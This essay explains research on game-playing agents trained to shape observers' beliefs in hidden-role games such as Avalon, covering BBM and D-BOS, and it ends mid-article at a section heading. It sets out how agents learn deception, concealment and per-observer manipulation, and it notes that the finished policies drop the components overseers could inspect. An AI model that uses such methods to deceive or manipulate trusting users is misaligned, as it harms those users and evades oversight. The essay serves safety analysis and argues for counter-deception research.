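# Agents that learn to shape beliefs in games: the risk of deception and the case for counter-deception research

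## What does it mean for a player to change what others believe?

Belief shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what somebody else believes. People do it in card games and job interviews, and researchers have built game-playing programs that learn to do it too. Such a program, called an agent, plays a game many thousands of times, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to a good result. Some of those actions help only because of what they lead the other players to think. The players or people whose beliefs may change are called observers, and their new beliefs may be more or less accurate than their old ones.

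In May 2026, the Purdue University computer scientists Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja published a method of this kind in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (D-BOS). They describe it as dual-use, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends. They hope it will lead to robots that coordinate better with human teammates and autonomous systems whose behaviour people can read, but they fear that somebody could use it to train agents that "systematically deceive human users". They say that D-BOS works within a fixed game with a known set of roles and does not extend to open-ended deception in ordinary language. They still call for counter-deception methods, meaning ways to detect deception, resist it or mislead the deceiver in return, but do not say what those methods might be.

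That statement is reassuring mainly because of the limit it claims, but the paper reports no experiment that supports the limit. None of the paper's games involves language. Yet it lists negotiation software that manages impressions among the settings where the problem arises, and such software is quite different from a board game with fixed roles. Whether the limit holds depends on how the methods work and what they need from a game. It also depends on what "deceive" means, which is less obvious than it looks when the deceiver is a program that can only walk, shoot or vote.

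### Two games with secret roles

D-BOS and its closest predecessor, Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM), originated in hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon. In these games, each player has a secret role that the others must infer from the player's behaviour.

Sane and colleagues used a simplified version of Avalon with two spies and three resistance players. The spies know each other, except in a harder variant, while resistance players know only their own role. Each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission and all five players vote on it. If a majority approves, the team goes on the mission, and any spy on it may secretly sabotage the mission. Resistance players cannot. The first side to win three missions wins the game, and the spies also win if five proposals in a row are rejected. Everyone sees the proposals, the votes and the number of sabotages, but not who committed them.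 This version has no discussion, so a spy can mislead the others only through proposals, votes and the choice of whether to sabotage.

At the start, a resistance player should give each of the other four players an even chance of being a spy. If a spy sabotages a two-player mission, a resistance player on that mission knows the other is a spy. A spy therefore has a reason to let an early mission succeed. Doing so loses the spy one point, compared with ten for the whole game, but may get the spy chosen for a later team.

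The other game is Rescue the General, which Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser built to study deception (*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, 2022). Its main scenario puts one red, one green and four blue players on a grid. The blue players know where a general is and try to drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red player does not know the location and has to find and kill the general. The green player earns points by chopping trees and has no stake in what happens to the general. Players don't know each other's teams and cannot speak. Red scores ten points for killing the general, loses ten if the general is rescued, and gets five if time runs out, so a red player who only keeps the blue team confused still does fairly well.

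Red players can see only six tiles away, and everyone else only five. Aitchison and colleagues wanted short vision so that two players might see quite different things, unlike in Avalon, where players share nearly all their information. A suspicious move on the grid gives away a player's role only to those who know it happened.

### How a belief moves

An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error, so behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. In a hidden-role game, the policy depends on the player's role. For example, a red player hunts for the general, while a lumberjack mostly does not. Without some such difference, an observer could learn nothing about a player's role from watching it act.

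The observer's belief is also a set of numbers: a probability for each role that another player might have. Take a blue player in Rescue the General who meets a stranger. One of the five other players is red, so the belief in "red" starts at 0.2. Suppose the observer expects red players to approach the general, chop wood or wait with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and expects everyone else to do so with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. (These numbers are for illustration, and they make the observer's job too easy, since in the real game blue players have business with the general as well.) The stranger approaches the general. Bayes' rule takes the probability of seeing a red player do that and divides it by the probability of seeing anyone do it:

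(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

One step towards the general has tripled the belief. The number by which an observation multiplies the probability of a hypothesis is its Bayes factor, here 3. (Statisticians often keep that name for the ratio 0.6/0.1, which multiplies the odds instead. Aitchison and colleagues use it in the sense given here.) The other two actions push the belief down:

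| What the stranger does | Probability if red | Probability if not red | Overall probability | Bayes factor for "red" | Belief in "red" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches the general | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Chops wood | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Waits | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

Each update starts from the belief left by the previous one. If a red player chops a tree before approaching the general, the observer's belief ends at about 0.27 instead of 0.6, because chopping the tree had already lowered it to 0.06. An innocent-looking action can still influence the observer's belief after later actions, so an agent can benefit from planning several steps ahead.

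All of this depends on what the observer expects red players to do. If red players always chopped wood and the observer knew it, chopping would raise the belief from 0.2 to about 0.38, since other players chop only 40% of the time. When the observer knows the red policy exactly and updates by Bayes' rule, no red player can push the belief below 0.2 on average. The best a red player can do is behave like the other players, which leaves the belief at 0.2. It can do better only if the observer has a wrong or outdated idea of how red players behave.

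Real observers may not do this calculation. Aitchison and colleagues note that their own agents make no explicit Bayesian updates, and they treat the rule as a workable approximation. But the red player does need some model of what the observer believes about red, which psychologists call second-order theory of mind. Aitchison and colleagues give the example of a red player who fires east, at the general, while a blue player watches. If the blue player knows that red can see the general, the shot nearly gives away that the shooter is red. If the blue player doesn't know the general is there, red may escape suspicion. To choose well, red has to estimate what blue thinks red can see.

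### Deception and its neighbours

A green player who chops a tree also lowers the observer's belief in "red" from 0.2 to 0.06. A red player in disguise would cause the same change with the same action, but here the observer's belief moves closer to the truth. Deception is therefore only one kind of belief shaping, and defining it requires a further condition.

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines deception for agents in games. One player deceives another about a proposition if the deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition although it is false, and the deceiver does not believe it. Nobody can look up what a trained network believes or intends, so the paper defines both by behaviour. A player believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted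 differently had it known the proposition was false. A player intends an effect if the effect was the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen something else had the effect already been in place.

The main example is a military bluff. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it either defends or retreats as an enemy watches. It gains 2 if the enemy does not attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreating. The enemy attacks a signaller that retreats but stays away from one that defends, which it takes to be strong. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends, and all three conditions hold. They do not all hold for a submarine whose honest message about a minefield gets garbled on the way, because it never intended the false belief, or for a tennis umpire who makes a wrong call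 in good faith.

Every signaller in the bluffing game defends, so seeing one defend gives the enemy no new information. A Bayesian enemy still assigns "strong" the correct probability of 0.9, so its belief has not changed in the sense of the table above. Ward and colleagues count the enemy as deceived because it acts as if it were certain. They concede that this all-or-nothing notion may be less precise than a graded one, and that behaviour may not always reveal beliefs and intentions. The difference matters for agents whose training works on probabilities. A fall from 0.2 to 0.06 becomes deception in Ward's sense only when the observer acts on it, for instance by letting the supposed lumberjack come along to the general.

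Definitions of deception differ on whether it requires intention. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), leaves intention out. Under its definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the signaller's own and responds sensibly to that belief, and the response benefits or could benefit the signaller. This is easier to test, but it would include mistakes that happen to help the signaller, so the survey also requires that the pattern recur and track the benefit. For agents trained to shape beliefs, the two approaches usually agree. If a red player chops wood only where chopping makes a blue player less suspicious, it passes both Ward's test for intention and Chen's test for benefit. Combining the two, deception can be defined as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold, in order to gain something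 by it.

A player can deceive others without speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out that an unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring. A red player can similarly deceive others with an axe.

Concealment differs from deception, at least in the narrower sense of causing a false belief. If a red player waits until no other player can see before turning towards the general, the observer's belief stays at 0.2, which leaves the observer ignorant but not mistaken. Some philosophers also count preventing a true belief as deception, and call it "negative deception". The argument for keeping the terms separate is that not knowing Estonia's capital differs from being wrongly sure that it is Riga.

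*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is the acceptable kind, in which the aim is open and the evidence stands up to scrutiny. The green player who chops a tree in full view of a nervous blue player, to show that it is no threat, comes as close to rational persuasion as a game without speech allows.

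Manipulation is harder to define. It steers someone's beliefs or choices covertly, or by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, and it may or may not involve a false statement. Definitions written with AI in mind tend to stress secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) to an objective hidden from the user. But manipulation can also be visible, as with nagging and guilt trips, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses to show why philosophers still have no agreed definition. In Avalon, a spy might vote with the same loyal player on every harmless proposal, counting on people's habit of trusting those who agree with them. The spy gives up nothing by casting these votes, so they are poor evidence of loyalty,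 and a careful reasoner would give them little weight. If the loyal player does come to trust the spy, the manipulation is also deception. This overlap is consistent with the view of Akbulut and colleagues, who class deception as a special case of manipulation.

### What the players agreed to

Hardly anyone thinks that the Avalon spy does something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation suggests that misdirection in games and athletic contests may not be wrong at all, rather than wrong but excusable. The natural explanation is that the players consent. They know that two of the five will try to mislead the rest, and they want to play that kind of game. *The Moral Poker Face*, a reply to László Mérő's defence of bluffing in everyday life, stresses that poker players know bluffing is part of the game, while people in everyday situations do not.

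Negotiation falls somewhere in between. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagined two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, each aware that the other does the same. On Carson's view, neither is lying, because neither vouches for the truth of what they say. If one of them were instead a first-time house buyer who took "that is the lowest I can go" at face value, the other could no longer use this excuse for the same words.

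A person who asks an AI system for advice is in the house buyer's position. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), manipulation involves covertly pursuing an aim that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. It is wrong because the user has not consented, and the lack of suspicion also makes it easier. An Avalon player starts by giving each opponent even odds of being a spy. Someone who trusts an assistant might start with a 0.01 probability that it is manipulating them, and the same evidence that took the blue player from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise that only to about 0.06.

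Consent to being deceived is also limited. Avalon players agree to be misled about who the spies are while the game lasts, which doesn't cover being misled about what the software does with their data. A system could not get that further consent by manipulating users into agreeing, because manipulation is commonly thought to undermine the consent it produces.

Every observer in the D-BOS and BBM experiments was another program, so no person's consent was at stake. But the reward does not depend on consent. A reward for winning at Avalon reinforces a misleading vote equally whether or not the other player agreed to the rules.

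## How do agents learn to shape beliefs?

A program can mislead an observer without learning anything if its designers know how the observer draws conclusions. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) shows this for routes on a map. In its example, a convoy is taking a VIP to one of five places, and an enemy will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The enemy favours the place towards which the convoy has made the most progress. That judgement depends only on the convoy's current position, not the route it took, so a planner can calculate in advance how near the convoy can get to its real destination before that destination looks likeliest. Until then, the convoy can create a false belief by heading for a wrong destination, or leave the enemy unsure by taking a route that fits several destinations equally well.

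Such a planner needs a complete map and an exact model of the enemy. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler called such assumptions unrealistic in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) and used reinforcement learning instead.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, had already shown that an agent can learn to hide its goal with no model of the observer at all. Their agent "Alice" knows which of two corners of a small grid holds a reward, and "Bob" has to infer it by watching Alice. Alice trains alone, to maximise

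expected game reward + β × information that Alice's actions give about the goal

The information term measures how far Alice's policy for the current goal differs from its average policy over both goals. When β is positive, Alice turns towards the goal at once. When β is negative, Alice walks straight up the grid and turns as late as it can without lengthening the trip. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it in this way than when Alice signalled it. In a second game, a stronger penalty on information led Alice to take a longer route about half the time, to fetch a master key that fitted both doors and so did not reveal its goal.

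A negative β can make Alice's actions uninformative, but the objective does not reward her for making Bob believe the goal is in the wrong corner. The information term cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero when Alice acts the same way whatever the goal.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. The reward compares a neighbour's likely next action with what the neighbour would have done, on average, had the agent acted differently. In a game about harvesting apples, one agent with this reward learned to move only when it was heading for an apple and to stand still otherwise. A neighbour who couldn't see the apple could tell from the movement that it was there. The reward did not require signals to be honest, and the researchers concede that an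 agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that this is not a problem for messages, because a listener that trains on its own game reward will ignore messages that don't help it. That seems right as long as the listener keeps learning, but one that has stopped learning could go on trusting a signal after it stopped being true.

### Shaping what an opponent learns

The name "opponent shaping" comes from different research, on agents that learn at the same time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two ordinary learning agents end up defecting because each treats the other's strategy as fixed.

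*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) changed what the agent maximises. Let θ₁ stand for the numbers that determine the agent's policy, θ₂ for the opponent's, and V₁ for the agent's expected reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on how the agent plays, so the agent can raise its own reward by influencing what the opponent learns. Two LOLA agents taught each other tit-for-tat, which means cooperating as long as the other does and answering defection with defection.

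LOLA uses second derivatives because the agent has to work out how a change in its own policy alters the direction in which the opponent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists three problems with LOLA: it needs the opponent's learning rule, its second derivatives are noisy, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Later methods avoid some of these problems. Advantage Alignment, for example, needs no second derivatives. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), it takes the opponent's gain from an action, weights it by how well the agent has done so far, and adds it to the agent's own gain. An agent that has done better than expected therefore leans towards actions that help the other player, which is a kind of reciprocity.

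LOLA shapes an opponent's policy, which changes only when the opponent learns. An observer's belief can change with every move, even if the observer never learns from one game to the next. BBM and D-BOS both shape beliefs, and D-BOS does so using LOLA's basic idea.

### BBM: a bonus for looking innocent

Aitchison and colleagues gave the red player in Rescue the General a second reward in addition to the game's own. At each step, red receives a bonus if its action is expected to lower another player's belief that it is red, and a penalty if the action is expected to raise that belief.

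As with the shot fired east, the bonus calculation starts with what the observer thinks red can see, not what red has actually seen. The probabilities in the running example apply to a blue player who assumes that red can see the general. Aitchison and colleagues use *h* with the subscripts *i, j, i* for player *i*'s estimate of player *j*'s estimate of what *i* has observed.

The software uses that estimate to calculate ρ, the Bayes factor for "red" from the earlier table. The bonus is −ln ρ. When red approaches the general, ρ is 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the bonus is −1.10. When red chops wood, ρ is 0.1/0.34 = 0.29 and the bonus is +1.22. Waiting earns +0.43. An action that every role is equally likely to take has a ρ of 1 and earns nothing. The same is true of any action in front of an observer who is already certain that the player is red. Red therefore has no reason to keep up a disguise that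 nobody can see or that has already failed.

Aitchison and colleagues added up the bonuses over the other living players, rescaled the total and gave it a weight of 0.5. At that weight, roughly a quarter of red's reward came from the bonus. They kept it small to keep red focused on winning, and phased it in over the first 10 million of 300 million training interactions so that red could learn the game first. They counted only a random tenth of the players who could not see red. Those players may find a body later and draw conclusions from it, but mostly they add noise.

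All this requires numbers that red cannot observe, especially how blue expects a red player in red's position to act. A separate network, the deception module, learns to predict these numbers. Every agent predicts how every other agent will act, and during training the software can show each agent what the others predicted about it. The researchers trained the module on these predictions. The module directly predicts how blue expects each role to act, without first reconstructing what blue thinks red has seen.

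The module served only to calculate the bonus, so the researchers discard it after training. The finished agent chooses its actions from its own surroundings and its memory of them. Training has built the disguise into the agent's policy, and no separate component holds an estimate of what blue believes.

### Does BBM look ahead?

Sane and colleagues call BBM's training signal myopic, since it computes each bonus from a single update. They are only partly right. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises its total reward over time, and Aitchison and colleagues put the bonus into the reward precisely so that agents would take later chances to deceive into account. The totals for two moves in the running example show what an agent would learn from this:

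| Two moves | Bonus for the first | Bonus for the second | Total | Belief in "red" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, approach | −1.10 | −0.41 | −1.50 | 0.90 |
| Approach, chop | −1.10 | +0.79 | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| Chop, approach | +1.22 | −1.53 | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| Chop, chop | +1.22 | +1.34 | +2.56 | 0.015 |

Chopping and then approaching gives the same total as approaching and then chopping. The total is always the logarithm of the first belief divided by the last, here log(0.2/0.27), because Bayes factors multiply and their logarithms add. Paying for every step thus comes to nearly the same thing as paying once for the final belief. (Nearly, because BBM's estimates of the observer's belief come from the deception module and need not follow Bayes' rule exactly.)

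Discounting changes this slightly. The BBM agents discount rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 70 steps away counts for about half. A red player who chops now and approaches 70 steps later gains 1.22 and loses only about 0.76 after discounting. The red player comes out ahead even though the observer ends up more suspicious than at the start.

The more serious problem with BBM is that it rewards changes in belief regardless of whether they affect the observer's behavior. Halving an observer's suspicion always earns a bonus of 0.69, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01. A blue player would probably treat red very differently at 0.8 and 0.4, but the same at 0.02 and 0.01. Replacing the second chop in the table with an approach lowers red's bonus by nearly 2.9 before weighting, however likely red is to reach the general. If red keeps following the bonus, it spends the game chopping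 trees, which keeps suspicion low but brings it no closer to winning.

### D-BOS: learning what a belief is worth

In D-BOS, Sane and colleagues replaced the fixed value of a belief with one the agent learns from its experience of the game. The method has four parts.

The first is a way of writing Bayes' rule that makes it easy to differentiate. For each role, take the logarithm of the observer's current belief and add the logarithm of the probability that a player in that role would have taken the observed action. Then apply the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and scales them to add up to one:

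new belief = softmax(log-probabilities of the action + log of old belief)

When red chops wood, the sum for "red" is log 0.2 + log 0.1 and the sum for "not red" is log 0.8 + log 0.4. Exponentiating gives 0.02 and 0.32, and scaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.06 for "red", as before. The rule is the same, but software that trains neural networks can now calculate how much the new belief would shift if the policy had given the action a slightly different probability.

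Next, the method chains *k* updates, with *k* set to 1, 3 or 5 in the experiments. For chopping and then approaching, the products are 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.012 for "red" and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.032 for "not red". Normalizing them gives the belief of 0.27. The logarithms of the factors add, so the final belief is as sensitive to the chop as to the approach. A longer chain lets training take account of earlier moves, but errors in the model of the observer also build up.

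The third part is the belief critic, a network that predicts how much game reward the agent will collect from now on. Its inputs are what the agent sees and estimates of what every observer believes about the agent's role. Sane and colleagues train it on earlier play, using the situation, the estimated beliefs at the time, and the reward that followed.

BBM assigns a loss of 0.31 to the belief of 0.27 after chopping and approaching, wherever it occurs. But if blue players shoot anyone they consider more likely than not to be red and leave everyone else alone, a belief of 0.27 is about as good for red as one of 0.015. A critic with enough experience would give the two nearly the same value, with a sharp drop around 0.5, and red could approach without losing much. If blue players instead kept away from anyone they thought had more than a 0.1 probability of being red, the critic would give 0.27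 a lower value, and D-BOS would push red towards more caution. The belief can also be irrelevant, for instance if red is already aiming at the general and will win on the next move.

Finally, the software holds the critic fixed and works backwards from its value, through the chain of updates, to calculate how to adjust the policy so that the final beliefs become more valuable. It adds this gradient as a correction to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that both research teams used. PPO continues to train the agent on the game reward itself. Sane and colleagues compute the correction once for each batch of play and spread it over the updates that follow.

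The correction changes how often the red policy makes moves like those in the chain, assuming that the observer will know about the change. It cannot replace an approach that has already happened with a chop. If red players approached the general less often, an approach would be weaker evidence that a player was red. For a final belief *b*, the strength of this effect is *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.24 after a single approach (*b* = 0.6) and 0.06 after a single chop. When suspicion lowers red's reward, the correction pushes down the probability of both moves, but pushes about four times as hard on the approach. The probabilities must add up to one, so red ends up approaching less and chopping more.

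This can go wrong when the observer is already suspicious. If the observer's belief is 0.6, another approach raises it to 0.9 and a chop lowers it to 0.27. The strength of the effect is then 0.09 for the approach and 0.20 for the chop. If the critic's value falls equally steeply at both points, the correction discourages the innocent move more than the guilty one, and red can learn to back off only from the ordinary game reward. Sane and colleagues say their gradient is most reliable while the observer is still uncertain, because errors in the estimated belief matter more near certainty, and this example gives another reason.

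### Hiding from enemies, showing allies

D-BOS can train an agent either to conceal its true role or to reveal it, because nothing in the method refers to deception. The gradient trains concealment if the critic's value falls as an observer becomes surer of the role. If the value rises instead, the gradient reverses and makes the policy more distinctive of the role, and so easier to recognise. A blue player in Rescue the General would have good reason to be recognised, since it takes two players to drag the general away. BBM would need a different formula to train this behaviour, because −log ρ penalises every action that reveals the true role.

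Both directions can matter in the same game. In the harder variant of Avalon, where the spies don't know each other, a spy might benefit greatly if only its partner worked out who it was. The critic takes the beliefs of all observers as a joint input, so it can learn that a spy is worse off when three of the players suspect it but better off when the fourth does.

This makes D-BOS more flexible than BBM, and in one respect more worrying. *AI Deception* distinguishes programmed deception, where the designers build a deceptive aim into the training objective, from emergent deception, which arises although nobody rewarded it as such. BBM is a clear case of programmed deception, because somebody had to choose to reward false beliefs, and that choice is visible in the code. D-BOS lies between the two. Its designers give the agent a way to change beliefs, but the game determines which way the beliefs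 change. A developer who trained an agent with D-BOS would get deception if deception earned the agent more reward, without having asked for it or perhaps even thought of it.

The critic offers some protection against such surprises. Sane and colleagues point out that developers can examine which beliefs it assigns high value, and so see what the agent is learning to make others think. If the critic's value rose steadily with a user's mistaken confidence, the developer would have a warning. This check is available to the people who train the agent and keep the critic. The finished policy can act without the critic, just as a BBM agent can act without its deception module, so someone with access only to the policy has no such values to examine.

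### One audience or several

Different observers may draw different conclusions from the same event. Suppose a spy in Avalon sabotages a two-player mission. The resistance player who went along knows who did it, so that player's belief that the saboteur is a spy rises from 0.5 to 1. The two resistance players who stayed behind see one sabotage and two suspects. Their belief ends up between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on how they expect two spies on the same mission to behave. The spy therefore loses one player's trust and almost none of the others'.

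An agent can exploit such differences only if it models its observers separately. D-BOS has two ways of estimating what an observer thinks the agent can see. In canonical mode, the agent uses its own observation for every observer. This is simple and avoids errors from another network, but every modeled observer makes the same inference from each action. Observers who start with the same belief will therefore always share the same belief, so the agent in effect models them as one observer.

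In estimated mode, another network predicts what each observer sees. For Avalon, Sane and colleagues used a small network with memory, which receives the agent's own observations so far and the observer's role and seat. The agent then calculates how probable its action would look from that observer's view. The same vote can therefore count as strong evidence for one player and weak evidence for another, and the gradient can favour votes that raise suspicion only among players whose suspicion does little harm. Estimated mode gave D-BOS its highest win rates in Avalon.

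The theory requires the predictor to estimate what the observer thinks the agent can see, but Sane and colleagues trained it to reproduce the observer's own view. It therefore models an observer who judges others as if they shared that view. This hardly matters in Avalon, where nearly everything except the roles is public. In Rescue the General, which is played on a grid, it would matter whenever a blue player could see the general and knew that red could not.

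## How well do these methods work, and what do they need from the game?

Aitchison and colleagues tested BBM in Rescue the General by training red players with and without the bonus for looking innocent, using four training runs for each group. They then measured how well the blue players could identify each player's role. Blue players gave the true role an average probability of 0.707 against ordinary red players and 0.617 against red players trained with the bonus.

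These are geometric averages, which multiply the probabilities together and take a root, so one badly wrong belief lowers the figure a lot. Aitchison and colleagues give a score of 0.659 for a player who ignores behaviour and only counts roles. That would be the score of a player who is certain of its own role and gives each of the other five a 0.2 chance of being red, since the sixth root of 1 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 is 0.659. If the scores are calculated this way and blue spreads its remaining suspicion evenly, 0.707 corresponds to a belief of about 0.28 that the red player is red, and 0.617 to about 0.14. The bonus would then have roughly halved blue's suspicion of the red player.

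Four runs are too few to show that the deceived blue players did worse than if they had not watched at all, even though 0.617 is below 0.659. The margin of ±0.08 on 0.617 gives a range from about 0.54 to 0.70, which includes 0.659 but stops just short of 0.707. So there is some evidence that the bonus made red harder to identify, but not that it left blue with false beliefs instead of no idea.

Red's score improved from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it. Red gets ten points for a kill, loses ten for a rescue and gets five when time runs out, so both scores mean that it usually lost. If those outcomes account for the whole score, red avoided a loss in 6–9% of games without the bonus and 14–19% with it, depending on how many of those games ran out of time.

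Without the bonus, red players did not learn to deceive, even though they had the most to gain from it, but the neutral green player did. In the terms of *AI Deception*, red's deception with the bonus was programmed and green's was emergent. It may therefore be hard to predict from a game's rules which players will become deceptive, since a prediction based on the rules here would have been red rather than green.

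### D-BOS in Avalon

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with BBM and with plain PPO, which trains on the game reward alone. After training, they froze all the policies and measured how well the shaping agent did. The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how far an average may be off by chance.

| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue the General, win rate | Coin game, score |
|---|---|---|---|
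| No shaping | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 1, estimated mode | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – | – |
| D-BOS, *k* = 3, estimated mode | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – | – |

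The clearest gain is in Avalon with estimated mode, where the agent models each observer separately. Each Avalon average comes from three training runs with different random starting points. Without shaping, the three win rates were 0.29, 0.34 and 0.40. The six runs in estimated mode ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. If the method made no difference, all six would beat all three about one time in 84. This is decent evidence that something in estimated mode helps. However, Sane and colleagues also tuned the strength of the shaping for each method in preliminary runs, which can make a method look better than it is.

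Without estimated mode, the case for shaping is much weaker. At *k* = 3, D-BOS had a win rate of 0.423, which is 0.08 higher than with no shaping, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.09. Sane and colleagues take the results for *k* = 3 and above as proof of "the necessity of multi-step belief planning", but *k* = 1, which looks only one update ahead, has the highest win rate in the table. Telling the observers apart seems to have helped more than looking further ahead. Nobody ran BBM in estimated mode, so it might have gained just as much from the same information.

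### Did the observers see through BBM?

BBM had lower averages than no shaping in all three games. Sane and colleagues attribute this to BBM's excessive caution, which they say "observers easily detect" by reasoning about what the agent wants them to think. They did not test this explanation. They report win rates and scores, but not what observers believed about BBM agents or how often observers identified them. The beliefs in the paper are the shaping agent's own estimates, and the observers need not form any beliefs.

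The one direct measurement is evidence against the idea that observers saw through BBM. In the experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, blue players were worse at identifying roles when red had trained with the bonus. A simpler explanation for BBM's losses is that its agents spent too much of the game looking innocent. A spy who never sabotages a mission avoids suspicion but loses the game. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train a classifier to guess each player's role from what the observers saw. If it were no more accurate for BBM agents than for ordinary ones, the observers are unlikely to have seen through BBM.

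In Avalon, the difference between BBM and the runs without shaping may be due to chance. BBM's three win rates were 0.44, 0.15 and 0.14, and the first is higher than the win rate of any of the three runs without shaping.

The result in Rescue the General is harder to dismiss, and it seems to contradict the earlier finding that the bonus improved red's score. The two experiments differ in what they measure and in length, since Sane and colleagues trained for 150 million steps and Aitchison and colleagues for 300 million. A red player gets five points but no win when time runs out, so a player who only delays the blue team can raise its score while winning less often.

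### Why longer planning may fail

In Rescue the General, D-BOS at *k* = 3 won about twice as often as agents without shaping, but the standard error of its win rate was 0.138. Sane and colleagues don't state how many runs they averaged. Three runs with win rates of 0.07, 0.07 and 0.48 would produce almost exactly the reported average and standard error, so one lucky run could explain the doubling. Every method's win rate also fell late in training as the blue team improved. D-BOS at *k* = 1 was the last to decline, at around 120 million steps, so the ranking depends partly on when training stops.

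At *k* = 5 the win rate dropped to 0.066. Sane and colleagues attribute this to errors in the agent's model of the observer, which build up over a longer chain of updates, and they prove a limit on how large the result can get. Let ε be the largest error, for any role, in the logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigns to an action. If ε is 0.1, the model's probabilities are off by up to about 10%. If the agent and the observer start from the same belief, then after *k* updates

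belief error ≤ 2*k*ε

Here the belief error is the sum, over all roles, of the absolute difference between the observer's belief and the agent's estimate of it. It can be at most 2, which happens when the observer is certain of one role and the agent thinks the observer is certain of another. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 for *k* = 1, 0.6 for *k* = 3 and 1.0 for *k* = 5. The bound holds because *k* updates add *k* log-probabilities to the logarithm of the starting belief, so the errors add up to at most *k*ε, and the softmax at most doubles that.

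For two roles, a belief error of 1.0 would mean the agent puts the observer's belief in "red" at 0.25 when it is 0.75. In practice the error cannot get that large, because the bound is loose. If the model is wrong by 0.1 in opposite directions for the two roles, the log-odds shift by 0.2 with each update and by 1.0 after five. That can turn a belief of 0.38 into 0.62, a belief error of 0.49. After three updates (*k* = 3), the worst case is about 0.30. Errors in different directions from one step to the next partly cancel, so the typical error is smaller still.

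The bound limits the error but doesn't imply that *k* = 5 will fail. In Avalon, *k* = 5 did about as well as *k* = 3, and in the coin game it had the best average. The explanation may still be right for Rescue the General, where players see little of one another's surroundings and the agent's model is probably worse. Checking it would require measuring ε in each game.

### Why confident observers are a problem

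Sane and colleagues also bound the error in the gradient. The bound contains the factor 1/*b*², where *b* is the smallest probability the observer assigns to any role. This factor is 25 when *b* is 0.2 and 10,000 when *b* is 0.01.

This is because Bayes' rule multiplies, so the ratio between the true belief and the estimate matters. Suppose an observer's belief in "red" is 0.01 and the agent estimates it as 0.02. The difference is only 0.01, but the estimate is twice the true value. If red now approaches the general, which in the running example is six times as likely for a red player as for anyone else, the observer's belief rises to 0.06 while the agent expects 0.11. If the agent had instead estimated a belief of 0.50 as 0.51, it would be wrong by only 0.005 after the same move.

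The gradient also becomes less informative near certainty, so Sane and colleagues built safeguards into the software. It can mix a small amount of a uniform belief into every estimate so that no role's probability reaches zero, give no weight to chains that end in near certainty, and clip corrections that are too large.

These measures keep training stable, but they also leave the agent with little to learn from observers who have made up their minds, such as a person who thinks there is only a 0.01 chance that their AI assistant is manipulating them. This protects such a person less than it seems to, because they already believe what a deceiver would want them to believe.

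### A game in which beliefs hardly matter

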